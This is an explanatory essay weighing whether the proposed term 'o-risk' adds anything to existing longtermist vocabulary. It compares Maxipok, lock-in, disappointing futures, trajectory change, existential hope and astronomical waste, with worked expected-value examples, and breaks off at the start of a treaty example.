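The commenter who raised the question of many groups also doubted that an AGI would stay the same. It would keep learning, which could change how it pursued its goals, and over millions of years its concepts might shift until the words in its constitution meant something different. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, which would give a regime repeated chances to escape its own rules. Backups protect the constitution against copying errors but less well against reinterpretation, since an AGI could preserve every word of a law guaranteeing "freedom" while gradually changing what counted as freedom.

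A lock-in doesn't have to be certain to matter. If the world government's 5% harm is negligible unless it becomes permanent, the government is worse than the status quo whenever the chance of permanence exceeds 20%, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in of some kind this century is at least as likely as extinction. That doesn't show the chance exceeds 20%, because if extinction had a 4% chance, as in the forecast MacAskill cited in his launch post, a 4% chance of lock-in would satisfy their claim. But a powerful government with AGI to enforce its laws would presumably be much more likely than average to become permanent.

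### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their argument for the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) discussed what would follow "if Maxipok is false". Cotton-Barratt (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*) objected that Maxipok is a heuristic, which can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow. Strong World Government shows that Maxipok can fail, but Bostrom never claimed that it couldn't.

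Cotton-Barratt thought they were really arguing against what he called "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone trying to do as much good as possible should be guided by the rule. He had argued against this claim himself and acknowledged that Bostrom sometimes wrote as if he supported it. In an earlier paper, Bostrom had told one kind of utilitarian to make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", which sounds stronger than a rule of thumb.

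Cotton-Barratt noted that the full article openly replaces the original rule with a more precise claim, but said he might not have accepted that claim even when he generally believed in Maxipok. To refute the precise claim, MacAskill and Assadi need only show that some important actions do a lot of good without reducing existential risk. Before giving up Maxipok, Cotton-Barratt would want practical guidance for finding such actions and a reason to think that people would do better by looking for them than by following the simpler rule. He thought the article suggested some promising actions but didn't show this.

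He also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy that he found much more plausible. On this version, *most* lock-ins with predictable, harmful effects on the long-term future would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise expect. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so Maxipok already implies that we should prevent them. Most real cases would then resemble the row in the earlier table where the government destroys 95% of the value, and few would resemble the rows where it destroys 5% or 60%.

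*No Easy Eutopia* gives this some support. If the value of the future is a product of many factors, a lock-in that permanently reduces one factor to a twentieth of what it would have been destroys 95% of the total value. But MacAskill's pessimism about surviving futures makes the weaker Dichotomy harder to satisfy. If a surviving civilisation would be worth only 10 on average without a lock-in, a harmful lock-in would have to leave it below 1 to count as a catastrophe. A lock-in that fixed the future's value at 5 would not count, even though it would destroy half the expected value.

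Even if most harmful lock-ins are catastrophic, the milder ones could matter more in total. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a lock-in that destroys 95% of the future's value and a 30% chance of one that destroys 20%. The expected loss is 1.9% from the first and 6% from the second. Cotton-Barratt accepted that there would be exceptions, including a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. He claims that the weaker Dichotomy could still guide many of our actions, but nobody has counted how many important decisions it can guide and how many it can't.

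### What would people do differently?

MacAskill and Assadi recommend replacing Maxipok with efforts to avoid harmful lock-ins and improve any that occur. They want people to work on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Existential risks can easily meet this threshold. For example, reducing the chance of survival from 80% to 79.9% lowers expected value by 0.125%. Decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems can also meet it, even when no possible outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

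Some of the suggestions are meant to delay irreversible decisions. Countries could agree to limit the computing power available for training AI, temporarily ban the settlement of space, or write treaties that expire unless governments renew them. Others are meant to improve those decisions, for instance by encouraging wide moral debate beforehand and ensuring that no single country or company controls AGI. Many of these suggestions would also appeal to someone who follows Maxipok, since they make a permanent dictatorship less likely. The clearest disagreements arise when reducing the risk of extinction requires giving someone a great deal of lasting power.

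A forum commenter worried that these aims would make cooperation harder. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, because this doesn't require them to accept anyone else's idea of a good future. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to lock in, so the commenter feared that abandoning Maxipok would push people towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps that one group takes to settle the future without everyone's consent.

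Maxipok's advantage here is smaller than it looks. On Bostrom's definition, preventing existential catastrophe includes preventing flawed realisation, and governments might disagree as much about what counts as a dismal flaw as about what an ideal future would be. They can easily agree that everyone dying would be bad, but that supports a rule about extinction, which is narrower than maxipok. Knowing the right goal may also not be enough to know what to do. A reader of the newsletter version of *Against Maxipok* complained that we don't know whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead with it would reduce existential risk.

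MacAskill and Assadi's proposals to postpone decisions fit the commenter's concern best. Rival governments could sign a temporary ban on claiming other star systems without agreeing on what anyone should eventually do with them. Each government would only have to prefer waiting to the risk of a rival claiming them first.

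## Which existing terms cover the same ground?

Several terms already exist for the losses and gains that Maxipok leaves out. The closest to "o-risk" is "disappointing future", from Dickens's essay *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, published on 3 September 2020, more than five years before Robins's post.

### Disappointing futures

The essay's main example of a disappointing future is the "naively extrapolated future", which Dickens thinks is close to what most people would predict for the world a thousand years from now. In this future, the population settles at around 10 billion, poverty disappears, and everyone is rich by today's standards and somewhat happier. Nobody settles other planets, and people still don't care about wild animals, whose suffering far outweighs human happiness.

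For the humans, this sounds like the "okay" future that Robins had in mind. It isn't necessarily worse than human extinction, because wild animals on Earth would go on suffering without us. But Dickens also considers a future in which people take wild animals to other planets, and thinks this could be worse than extinction. Robins's definition would exclude such a future, since it isn't okay. Dickens's definition rules out dystopias, but "dystopia" seems an odd word for a future in which people live happily and never think about the animals around them.

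Dickens's other examples fit "o-risk" better. In one, humanity never leaves the solar system, much like the people in the quiet future. In another, humanity spreads through the galaxy but keeps using most of its energy on things that have no value in themselves, such as heating and transport, when it could have supported far more beings with far better lives. Both examples depend on something like the total view in population ethics, on which it is a loss if happy people never exist.

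A future like this can come about without anything going wrong. Dickens argues that life has improved mainly because people gain by trading with each other, which doesn't help those who can't trade, such as animals and people who don't yet exist. People also often fail to act on their values. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of respondents said animals should have the same rights as people, but only about 5% were vegetarian.

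To show how much could be at stake, Dickens supposes that extinction, staying on Earth and settling the galaxy are equally likely, and that a settled galaxy would be a trillion times as valuable as a civilisation confined to Earth. Dickens concludes that eliminating the chance of staying on Earth would do a trillion times as much good as eliminating the chance of extinction. But this assumes that humanity would always stay on Earth if we prevented extinction. If we instead divide the eliminated outcome's probability equally between the other two, eliminating either extinction or staying on Earth raises the chance of settling the galaxy from 1/3 to 1/2, so the two are almost equally valuable.

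The definition also sets no threshold for how much potential a civilisation must leave unrealised. Dickens surveyed members of a Facebook group for effective altruists and received 12 responses. On average, they gave a 19% chance that humanity would achieve its potential and a 39% chance that civilisation would last and avoid dystopia without achieving it, which leaves 42% for existential catastrophe. Dickens also asked more precisely how likely it was that the long-term future would be better than today but less than 1,000 times better. The average answer was 41%, but some people's answers to the two questions were far apart, so they probably had different ideas of what it would mean to fall short. With only 12 responses, the averages are weak evidence, and the answers to every question ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more.

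### Trajectory changes

"Disappointing future" describes how civilisation turns out, whereas "trajectory change" describes a shift in where it is heading. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, suggests thinking of the future as a collection of graphs with time on the horizontal axis. One graph might show how rich people are, another how happy they are, and another how well things are going overall. Together, the graphs summarise the world's development trajectory.

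Beckstead distinguishes trajectory changes, which alter the path of the world's development, from proximate benefits and from speeding up development. If you cure a child's blindness, the child's better life is a proximate benefit. The child may also grow up to be more productive and make the country's economy develop very slightly faster, which moves the world more quickly along the same path. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have, so his invention mostly sped up development. But the framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and theirs is now hard to change, so Beckstead thinks writing it probably changed the course of history.

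Trajectory changes can be any size, from losing a much-loved species of dolphin to preventing an existential catastrophe. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might improve the whole future by a small fraction, and Beckstead thinks even a millionth would be worth taking seriously. Beckstead points out elsewhere that trajectory changes can matter even if they don't affect how many people live in the future.

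Beckstead also thinks small changes call for different work. We can investigate particular existential risks and try to reduce them, but no one could have predicted the lasting influence of Jesus's life. So the best way to create good trajectory changes may be indirect, such as improving education or political systems.

The term "trajectory change" covers any lasting change that turns a great future into an acceptable one, or the reverse. It also covers changes between bad futures, such as a lasting rise in value from −50 to −40. But it leaves out the case that most concerns MacAskill. If civilisation is already heading for a future worth 10 and ends up there, its trajectory hasn't changed, even though it has missed 90% of the best feasible value.

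Some writers use "trajectory change" more narrowly than Beckstead. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, excludes improvements achieved by preventing existential catastrophe, so saving humanity from extinction doesn't count. The improvements must also last extremely long, matter morally, and not have been going to happen a little later anyway. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* discusses speeding up progress alongside improving our values before they become locked in, although Beckstead had treated faster development as a separate kind of benefit.

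### Population and wellbeing

The older post that Guthmann linked to in his reply to Robins arranges changes like these in a hierarchy. Its author had found existing terms unsuitable for building an expected-value model of the long-term future. The top-level terms are *longtermist progress* and *longtermist regress*, which mean any noteworthy increase or decrease, respectively, in the long-term future's expected value. They are slightly broader than "trajectory change" because they also cover changes that don't persist, such as a brief period of enormous value. The author deliberately left room for pandemics, economic turmoil and failing states, in case fairly likely but minor setbacks turn out to matter a great deal.

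The next level separates changes in population from changes in average wellbeing. A *contraction* noticeably reduces the number of people we expect to live, and an *expansion* increases it. Other events raise or lower the average wellbeing of each person. The classification then separates contractions that take civilisation back past a milestone from those that don't. A milestone is an achievement that seems essential for humanity ever to support astronomical numbers of people. Losing most industrial technology would take us back past one, but a temporary slowdown in research would not.

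A milestone doesn't have to be good in itself. The author counts developing weapons that could destroy civilisation as a milestone, because a society could hardly acquire the technology to settle other planets without also acquiring such weapons.

The hierarchy separates two ways a future can fall short, which Robins's definition combines. The quiet future is disappointing because it has so few people, while a galaxy full of people with mediocre lives would be disappointing because their wellbeing is low. Population can also grow while average wellbeing falls, as would happen if a totalitarian government spread across the universe and oppressed people everywhere. The author thought this could be much better or much worse than extinction, depending on how oppressive the government was.

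In the original version of the post, every longtermist regress had to be a contraction, a decrease in average wellbeing, or both. A commenter found a counterexample. Suppose we are certain that the future will have a population of 3 and an average wellbeing of 3, both in very large units. An event then replaces this future with a coin toss between a large population with poor lives and a small population with excellent ones.

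| | Population | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original future | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Heads | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Tails | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Expected value of the coin toss | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The event raises the expected population and the expected average wellbeing from 3 to 4, so it is an expansion and an increase in average wellbeing. But the future's total wellbeing falls from 9 to 7 whichever way the coin lands, so the event is also a longtermist regress.

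The post's method was to multiply the two expected values to get the expected total, which here gives 4 × 4 = 16. This works only if population and average wellbeing are uncorrelated, but in the example wellbeing is high exactly when population is low. The two could also be negatively correlated in reality, since a civilisation might have to choose between supporting more people and giving each person more resources.

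The author accepted the objection and concluded that expected value probably can't be divided cleanly into simple factors without strong assumptions. The revised post treats changes in population and wellbeing as heuristics, which are useful when one changes and the other stays about the same. The author still considered them more accurate than sorting events into existential risks and everything else. The commenter agreed that the distinction was useful in theory, but thought it might be less so in practice unless the correlations were weak.

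We could fix the calculation by dividing the expected total by the expected population. This gives 7/4 = 1.75 for the coin toss, compared with 3 before, so the event would count as a decrease in wellbeing. But average wellbeing is 1 in one possible future and 7 in the other, so 1.75 isn't the average in either.

Other commenters questioned the moral assumptions. One pointed out that a contraction would be good if the average life were worse than no life. Another thought the hierarchy assumed total utilitarianism, although longtermists can hold many other ethical views. The author replied that "average value" could replace "average wellbeing", but that it might sound like it meant people's personal values.

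### Existential hope

"Trajectory change" and "longtermist progress" both include improvements of any size. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) introduces "existential eucatastrophe" for extremely large improvements and "existential hope" for the chance of one. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of many fairy tales. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and the rise of intelligence may have been another, if it wasn't inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible example.

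Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrived at the idea through a case much like Greaves's dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. On the figures used earlier, the takeover lowers expected value from 8 to 0.08. If people escape, the recovery is a eucatastrophe. If escape becomes impossible, expected value falls to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count as a second existential catastrophe. This loss is only about a hundredth as large as the first, but it removes all the remaining expected value.

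We could also describe a merely acceptable future as one in which humanity never achieves a eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that on Bostrom's definition, which compares us with the best we could achieve, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find it more natural to reserve both words for events. If life never begins on a planet where it could have, they would say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen, not that a catastrophe lasted for billions of years. We could describe many of the futures that worried Robins in the same way.

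Greaves uses a simple model to show when reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are the same thing. In the model, something, S, may or may not happen. The future is far better with S than without it, but even without S it is far better than extinction. If S is neither very likely nor very unlikely, learning that it will happen would raise expected value by a large fraction, and learning that it won't would lower it by a large fraction. S happening is then a eucatastrophe and S not happening is a catastrophe, so anything that makes S more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

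To put numbers on this, let the future be worth 100 if S happens and 20 if it doesn't.

| Chance of S | Expected value | Gain if S happens | Loss if S doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 76 (317%) | 4 (17%) |
| 50% | 60 | 40 (67%) | 40 (67%) |
| 95% | 96 | 4 (4%) | 76 (79%) |

If we count any change of more than 50% as large and S has a 50% chance of happening, S is a eucatastrophe and its failure is a catastrophe. At 5%, S is still a eucatastrophe, but its failure is not a catastrophe because we already expected S not to happen. At 95%, only the failure counts as large, because S is close to the status quo. There can also be a hope without a matching risk if we don't regard the failure of S as an event, as in Greaves's example of never settling another planet.

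The choice of threshold also matters. Expected value in this example can't be higher than 100, so a fall to 20 removes at most 80% of it. If only a loss of more than 90% counts as a catastrophe, the failure of S can't be a catastrophe, however likely S was.

Raising the chance of S by 5 percentage points always adds 0.05 × 80 = 4 to expected value, whether we call this reducing existential risk, increasing existential hope or both. If a future worth 20 is acceptable but much worse than it could have been, raising the chance of S also reduces an o-risk in every row of the table.

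Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that trying to prevent specific threats reduces existential risk, while preparing humanity for whatever obstacles may come increases existential hope. Greaves doesn't see why preparation should belong with hope in particular. If the obstacles turn out to be new dangers, preparing for them indirectly reduces existential risk.

### Astronomical waste

A civilisation can also lose value by taking a long time to reach a good future. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that advanced technology could allow an enormous number of people to live happily across the accessible universe. Every year we delay developing this technology and settling space, people who could have had lives worth living never exist. On plausible assumptions, this loss is extremely large.

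Bostrom thought utilitarians should try to make technological development safe rather than as fast as possible, so that humanity is more likely to settle the universe eventually. For example, if a flourishing civilisation would last a billion years, a delay of one year would lose about a billionth of its value. Raising the chance that it ever exists by one percentage point would be worth a hundredth of its value, as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years.

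A loss can therefore be huge in absolute terms but tiny compared with the value of the whole future. If humanity reached the best feasible future a year late, the waste would be astronomical, but the future would still score almost exactly 100 and wouldn't be disappointing. A civilisation that never left its own planet, like the one in the quiet future, would lose value through delay every year, while one that settled the galaxy promptly and then used it badly would lose none this way.

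Later writers often use "astronomical waste" more loosely. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, they usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion into space. Carl Shulman, for instance, used it for the loss we could expect if an asteroid wiped out humanity. In this sense the term covers both extinction and a future in which humanity expands into space but uses it badly. The page suggests "astronomical stakes" for this idea, so that "astronomical waste" can keep its original meaning.

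### I-risk and other letters

Unlike most of these terms, "i-risk" specifies what is missing from people's lives in a disappointing future, namely a sense of purpose. In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy applied the Japanese idea of *ikigai*, a reason or purpose to live, to a world in which AI changes how people spend their days. Their paper *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe* presents i-risks as a category that complements x-risks and s-risks.

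Yampolskiy described all three on Lex Fridman's podcast. A listener's LessWrong post, *s risk mass suffering of humans*, summarises them as outcomes where everyone is dead, everyone wishes they were dead, or AI systems have taken over everything and humanity no longer has any reason to exist. IAI's *The Japanese philosophy that could save us from AI* suggests that losing one's *ikigai* could be worse than losing one's job.

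A comfortable civilisation in which nobody had anything worthwhile to do could be the outcome of both an i-risk and an o-risk. But people in the quiet future might have friends, projects and a strong sense of purpose, even though their civilisation would achieve only 40% of the best feasible value. Someone who thinks only happiness matters would also see nothing wrong with a purposeless life if it were happy enough. I-risk therefore covers some disappointing futures, but it depends on a particular view of what makes a life go well.

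A LessWrong commenter suggested "a-risk" for the danger that our civilisation will destroy alien life, and "l-risk" for the danger of killing all life on Earth, which would leave nothing from which a new civilisation could evolve. In the forum discussion about abbreviating "extinction risk", another person proposed "a-risk" for annihilation. Neither meaning of "a-risk" seems to be in common use.

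### The terms compared

"Disappointing future" comes closest to what Robins wanted to name, because it also describes an outcome and doesn't require an event. The terms from Beckstead, from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and from the hierarchy describe changes, so they can leave out a mediocre future that we expected all along.

| Term | What it covers | How large the loss or gain must be | Losses or gains? | Does it require an event? |
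|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-risk (Robins) | Acceptable futures that fall far short of the best | "Much worse" than optimal, with no figure | Losses | No |
| Disappointing future (Dickens) | Futures without extinction, collapse or dystopia in which civilisation never realises its potential | No threshold | Losses | No |
| Trajectory change (Beckstead) | Lasting changes in how the future unfolds | Any size | Both | It requires a change, which may have many small causes |
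| Longtermist progress or regress | Changes in the long-term future's expected value | "Noteworthy" | Both | It requires a change, which may be brief |
| Existential eucatastrophe (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Sudden improvements in humanity's prospects | "Much more" expected value than before | Gains | Yes |
| Astronomical waste (Bostrom) | Value lost through delay in developing technology and settling space | No threshold, though even a year's delay is very costly | Losses | No |
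| I-risk (Ziesche and Yampolskiy) | Loss of purpose | Humanity as a whole, as Yampolskiy describes it | Losses | Not necessarily |

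## Would a new term make discussion clearer?

"Disappointing future" already covers nearly everything Robins described, so "o-risk" is worth adding only if it does something the existing term doesn't. A label can remind people that a problem exists and help them compare it with others. "O-risk" is better suited to reminding than to comparing, because it doesn't specify how much value is at stake.

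### The case for the term

Anyone who takes "x-risk" to mean extinction and "s-risk" to mean vast suffering has no equally short name for a future in which people live comfortably but achieve little of what they could have. Robins called that outcome "still quite tragic". Someone listing x-risks and s-risks to work on could easily leave it out.

Dickens kept such futures separate from existential catastrophes because preventing them might take quite different work. If civilisation "putters around on earth for a few billion years" and dies when the Sun expands, it may technically have suffered an existential catastrophe, but people who try to reduce existential risk almost always focus on near-term extinction or global disasters. In 2020 Dickens thought disappointing futures mattered about as much as existential risks, to within a factor of ten, yet had received almost no discussion. Dickens's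 friends who prioritised existential risk tended to dismiss them as too unlikely.

A name similar to "x-risk" might have helped people take the subject seriously. But such a name wasn't essential, since Forethought later published a series on the subject without one.

"O-risk" may also be less misleading than "disappointing future". In a comment on Dickens's essay, William Kiely called the latter a bit of a misnomer, because many of the futures it covers would be astronomically good. But the "O" stands for "okay", which is also an odd word for such futures, so the new term avoids the problem only for readers who don't know what the letter stands for.

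### The case against it

Several existing terms overlap with "o-risk", and one already covers partial losses. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* suggests "non-existential trajectory change" for an event that destroys some of humanity's potential but not the vast majority of it, and adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant. The phrase is clumsy, but unlike "o-risk", it makes clear how these losses relate to existential catastrophes.

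Robins's definition also needs standards for "okay" and "optimal". "Okay" could mean that the people in a future are glad to be alive, that the future is better than extinction, or that it achieves some reasonable share of what was possible. It might also have an upper limit. Robins contrasted a "merely okay" future with a great one, and many people would call common-sense utopia great, so it might not count as the outcome of an o-risk, however far it fell short of optimal. "Optimal" is just as unclear. It could mean a perfect future or the best one we could realistically reach, and a civilisation that wastes most of the universe can be far from perfect but close to the best we could realistically reach.

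The word "risk" is awkward if we should expect the future to fall short. In another comment on Dickens's essay, Stefan Schubert reported that he and his colleagues had asked people how good the world would become if humanity survived for a very long time. On a scale where 1 meant much worse than the present, 4 about as good and 7 much better, the average answer was 4.48. If today's world counts as okay, many of these people expected the kind of future Robins wanted to warn them about.

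A very likely outcome can still be a risk in the technical sense. But the probability of an o-risk outcome can rise when our prospects improve. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 70% chance of an okay future worth 40 and a 10% chance of the best feasible future, worth 100. The expected value is

0.7 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 38.

If we remove the danger of extinction and the other two probabilities grow in proportion, the chance of the okay future rises to 87.5% and the chance of the best one to 12.5%. The expected value rises to 47.5, a large improvement, yet the o-risk has grown. We could also eliminate the o-risk by making extinction certain. Extinction could also prevent s-risks, but few people would consider a lower chance of a pleasant future to be progress.

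Adding "o-risk" wouldn't give us a complete set of labels either. Suppose civilisation collapses permanently and a few million survivors live as subsistence farmers, barely getting by. Humanity isn't extinct, the total suffering may never exceed what Earth has already seen, and nobody would call the future okay. If "x-risk" refers only to extinction, none of the three terms covers this disaster. The broad meaning of "x-risk" does, but it also already covers some of the futures that Robins thought had no name.

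Greaves has some sympathy with people who think "existential" is the wrong word for catastrophes that humanity survives. Ideally, she would give the broad concept a different name, but she keeps the usual one for continuity. A better name for the broad concept would make discussion of the permanent collapse clearer, but "o-risk" would not.

### Four precise versions

How much the vagueness matters depends on whether different ways of removing it give different answers. Here are four versions of the proposal:

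- Robins's wording, with "okay" in its everyday sense: the future is okay but much worse than it could have been.
- A band: the future is worth between 10, which we can treat as the lowest acceptable score, and 50.
- A partial loss: an event permanently lowers the future's expected value, but by too little to be an existential catastrophe.
- A remainder: something makes the long-term future worse and is neither an x-risk nor an s-risk.

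In this comparison, an existential catastrophe is a loss of more than 90% of expected value, and an s-risk must involve severe suffering far beyond all that has existed on Earth. The comparison also assumes that happiness and suffering have equal weight, and that humanity would otherwise reach the best feasible future. The civilisation with mass animal suffering has 60 units of happiness and 20 of severe suffering, so it is worth 40. The civilisation that never leaves Earth is also worth 40 on some moral views, but almost nothing on a linear view, so it appears twice.

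| Case | Value | Robins's wording | Band | Partial loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| A permanent tyranny of misery | Below 0 | No | No | No | No |
| A happy civilisation with mass animal suffering | 40 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No, because it is an s-risk |
| A happy civilisation that never leaves Earth | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same civilisation on a linear view | Almost 0 | Yes | No | No | No |
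| A lasting 5% loss | 95 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All four versions exclude extinction and the miserable tyranny, and all include the Earthbound civilisation if it is worth 40, but they differ on everything else.

On a linear view, the Earthbound civilisation is an o-risk outcome only on Robins's wording. Its people are happy, so it is okay in the everyday sense. But it achieves so little of the best feasible value that it falls below the band, and losing the rest is an existential catastrophe. This is an awkward result, because people with linear views have the most reason to worry about a happy civilisation that stays on Earth. Lowering the band's floor to just above 0 would include this civilisation, but it would also include many existential catastrophes. On a linear view, then, a precise definition can't both include every pleasant future that falls far short and avoid overlapping with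 existential catastrophe.

Whether the future with animal suffering is an o-risk depends on whether we count the animals and how much weight we give suffering relative to happiness. If we ignored the animals, the future would be worth 60, which is above the band. If we gave suffering three times the weight of happiness, it would be worth 0, which is below it. The future falls within the band only if suffering has between 0.5 and 2.5 times the weight of happiness. People who agree about how many animals suffer, and how badly, could therefore disagree about whether this is an o-risk.

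*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the 5% loss in its case against Maxipok. Robins's wording and the band both exclude this loss, because a future worth 95 is near-best. The partial-loss version includes it, but needs a minimum size of loss, or every slight but lasting harm would be an o-risk. One option is MacAskill and Assadi's threshold for grand challenges, 0.1% of expected value.

The table also assumes that we would otherwise reach the best feasible future. If we already expected a mediocre future, reaching it would be no loss, so the partial-loss version would exclude it, as Greaves's definition does.

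The remainder version of "o-risk" depends on the disputed definitions of "x-risk" and "s-risk", and it gives some absurd results. Suppose "x-risk" means only extinction, and a permanent tyranny rules so few people that their suffering never exceeds what Earth has already seen. The tyranny is then neither an x-risk nor an s-risk, so it counts as an o-risk, alongside a civilisation where everyone is happy.

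### Does the boundary mark anything?

One argument against naming a category is that nothing important changes at its boundary. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum wanted a term for risks of serious suffering that might not be large enough to be s-risks, such as the factory farming of aliens. Someone who had researched how to reduce s-risks suggested "catastrophic suffering risk", but didn't think the lack of a standard term mattered much. The researcher argued that the line between existential and merely catastrophic risks is important because humanity can never recover from an existential catastrophe. The researcher saw no such discontinuity for s-risks, and so thought we should treat a risk slightly too small to be an s-risk in the same way as one just large enough.

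The person who asked found this helpful. They had been wasting time trying to decide whether their subject was an s-risk instead of writing about it. They also thought it odd that "catastrophic suffering risk" means something milder than "suffering risk".

Nothing changes sharply at the upper limit of an o-risk. A future worth 49 is only slightly worse than one worth 51, and we would have almost equal reason to improve either. Below 0, extinction is preferable to survival, but "worse than extinction" already describes those futures clearly. No comparable change occurs at a floor of 10.

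A merely acceptable future can also become impossible to improve. Suppose a comfortable civilisation will be worth 90 if it eventually changes course and 40 if it never does. While it has an 80% chance of changing course, its expected value is

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80.

If its government then adopts a constitution that nobody can amend, and this rules out the change, the expected value immediately falls from 80 to 40. That is an excellent reason to act before the constitution takes effect. But a dreadful or nearly perfect civilisation could also adopt such a constitution. The sudden drop comes from lock-in, which already has a name and isn't part of Robins's definition.

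Unrecoverability may also be a less sharp boundary than the researcher thought. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, sees little reason to divide disasters into recoverable and unrecoverable, because recovery is a matter of probability. If one disaster leaves a 3% chance of ever reaching the stars and another leaves 5%, people might call both unrecoverable, although the second preserves two thirds more of the expected value from reaching them. On some assumptions, our chances are already so low that we may be in an "unrecoverable" state today. Arepo also finds it hard to imagine a realistic tyranny or resource shortage so permanent that someone maximising expected value would stop trying to reach the stars.

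If this is right, much of the boundary around existential catastrophe is at least as vague as the boundary around o-risk, though extinction is an obvious exception.

A word can be useful without a sharp boundary. Arepo's own example of a difference in quantity is hills and mountains, and people find both words helpful, although someone planning a climb will also want to know the height.

### Thresholds and expected value

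Arepo wrote the post to explain why the hierarchy of longtermist concepts that Guthmann linked to doesn't use the standard terms. Arepo mainly objects that some assumptions began as rules of thumb and then became part of the vocabulary, so people now ask whether something passes a threshold when they should be estimating expected value.

On one common definition, for example, a "global catastrophe" causes at least ten million deaths or $10 trillion of economic damage. Arepo pointed out that Covid had caused about 6 million confirmed deaths, probably over 20 million in total, and more than $10 trillion of losses, but wasn't sure that longtermists treated it as a global catastrophe. A fixed sum also represents a different share of the world economy over time. The economy was about two and a half times as large as it had been 20 years earlier, so the same loss in around 2000 would have been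 proportionally two and a half times as harmful.

Focusing on disasters above a certain size assumes that we can be more confident about the long-term effects of larger disasters. This seems right for extinction, but nobody had shown that it holds for disasters short of extinction. Arepo thought that even a setback like the 2008 financial crisis might slightly raise the chance that humanity dies out early.

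A new category for acceptable but disappointing futures would add another threshold. Suppose the category covers futures with a value between 10 and 50. A project that raises the value of a surviving civilisation from 48 to 52 would then eliminate an o-risk. A project that raises it from 52 to 90 wouldn't affect one, although it would do more than nine times as much good. People who already ignore anything above the threshold for existential catastrophe might learn to care about futures between 10 and 50, but then ignore everything above 50.

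This might not happen, since people can use "poverty" without believing that someone just above the poverty line needs no help. But it may have happened with Maxipok, which Arepo thinks has gone from a rule of thumb to something like an absolute principle without anyone rigorously defending the change.

Arepo suggests that terms for expected-value reasoning should relate to one another in well-defined ways and should separate things into categories only when they differ in kind. They should also stay close to ordinary language and avoid connotations that aren't in their definitions. O-risk does poorly on all of these criteria. It can overlap with both x-risk and s-risk, it marks off part of a continuous range, the "o" needs explaining, and "risk" suggests that a better future was likely. Arepo acknowledges that plain language and precision often conflict, so any term will involve some compromise,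 but "disappointing future" at least uses ordinary words.

A familiar word can mislead people even when its official definition is sound. In a discussion under Arepo's post, a user called Fai objected to longtermists' talk of "humanity" and "future people" when many of them care about all sentient beings. Another user, Pablo, pointed to Ord's explanation that his definition doesn't exclude other sentient beings. Fai replied that many people never see such explanations, and that even those who do may think mainly about humans. The word "okay" could have the same effect. Someone who hears of an okay future will probably imagine contented people and may forget to ask about animals.

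Arepo thinks it is often more helpful to discuss a specific scenario, such as the systematic oppression of animals, than to argue about whether it is a suffering catastrophe. The same is true of most o-risks. If someone says "people settle other planets and take factory farming with them", a listener learns what might go wrong and gets some idea of what to work on.

### When a narrower term helps

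Greaves gives a reason to keep some categories. We can replace or supplement the value judgements in a definition with a description of the cases we believe matter most. The new definition will usually be narrower, but it can focus attention on those cases. Her example is the requirement that an existential catastrophe be permanent, which excludes the case of the sadist. However, a more informative definition is less simple and applies less widely.

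Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. Some scientists discourage explicit value judgements and might find such a definition easier to discuss. Greaves isn't convinced, and would keep the concept evaluative while having researchers study particular events, such as lock-ins, in more neutral terms. A descriptive definition also doesn't remove disagreements about value. People can agree on which events are existential catastrophes, but may still disagree about how bad such a catastrophe is. With an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but may disagree about which events qualify.

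This gives only limited support to "o-risk", because both "okay" and "much worse than optimal" are value judgements. A term that followed Greaves's advice would describe something we could recognise without first agreeing on ethics, such as humanity surviving for a million years without settling another star system. Settling another system or not is also a fairly sharp distinction, of the kind Arepo thinks deserves a category. People who want to fill the galaxy and people who would rather leave it alone could both estimate how likely this outcome is, then argue separately about whether to regret it.

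A narrower term could leave out a civilisation that settled the galaxy but treated digital minds badly, or one that filled it with the wrong kind of happiness. We would need several narrow terms to replace one broad one, and each would reflect someone's guess about which failures are most likely. Since we know so little about how a surviving civilisation might fall short, a broad term could remind people to look for failures that nobody has described yet. This is probably the best reason for having a general term, though "disappointing future" works just as well as a new one.

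### Three ways to describe a treaty

Suppose the world's governments are about to sign a treaty that permanently bans the settlement of other star systems. Life on Earth will remain pleasant. An opponent of the treaty thinks the future is worth 50 on average without it and exactly 40 with it.

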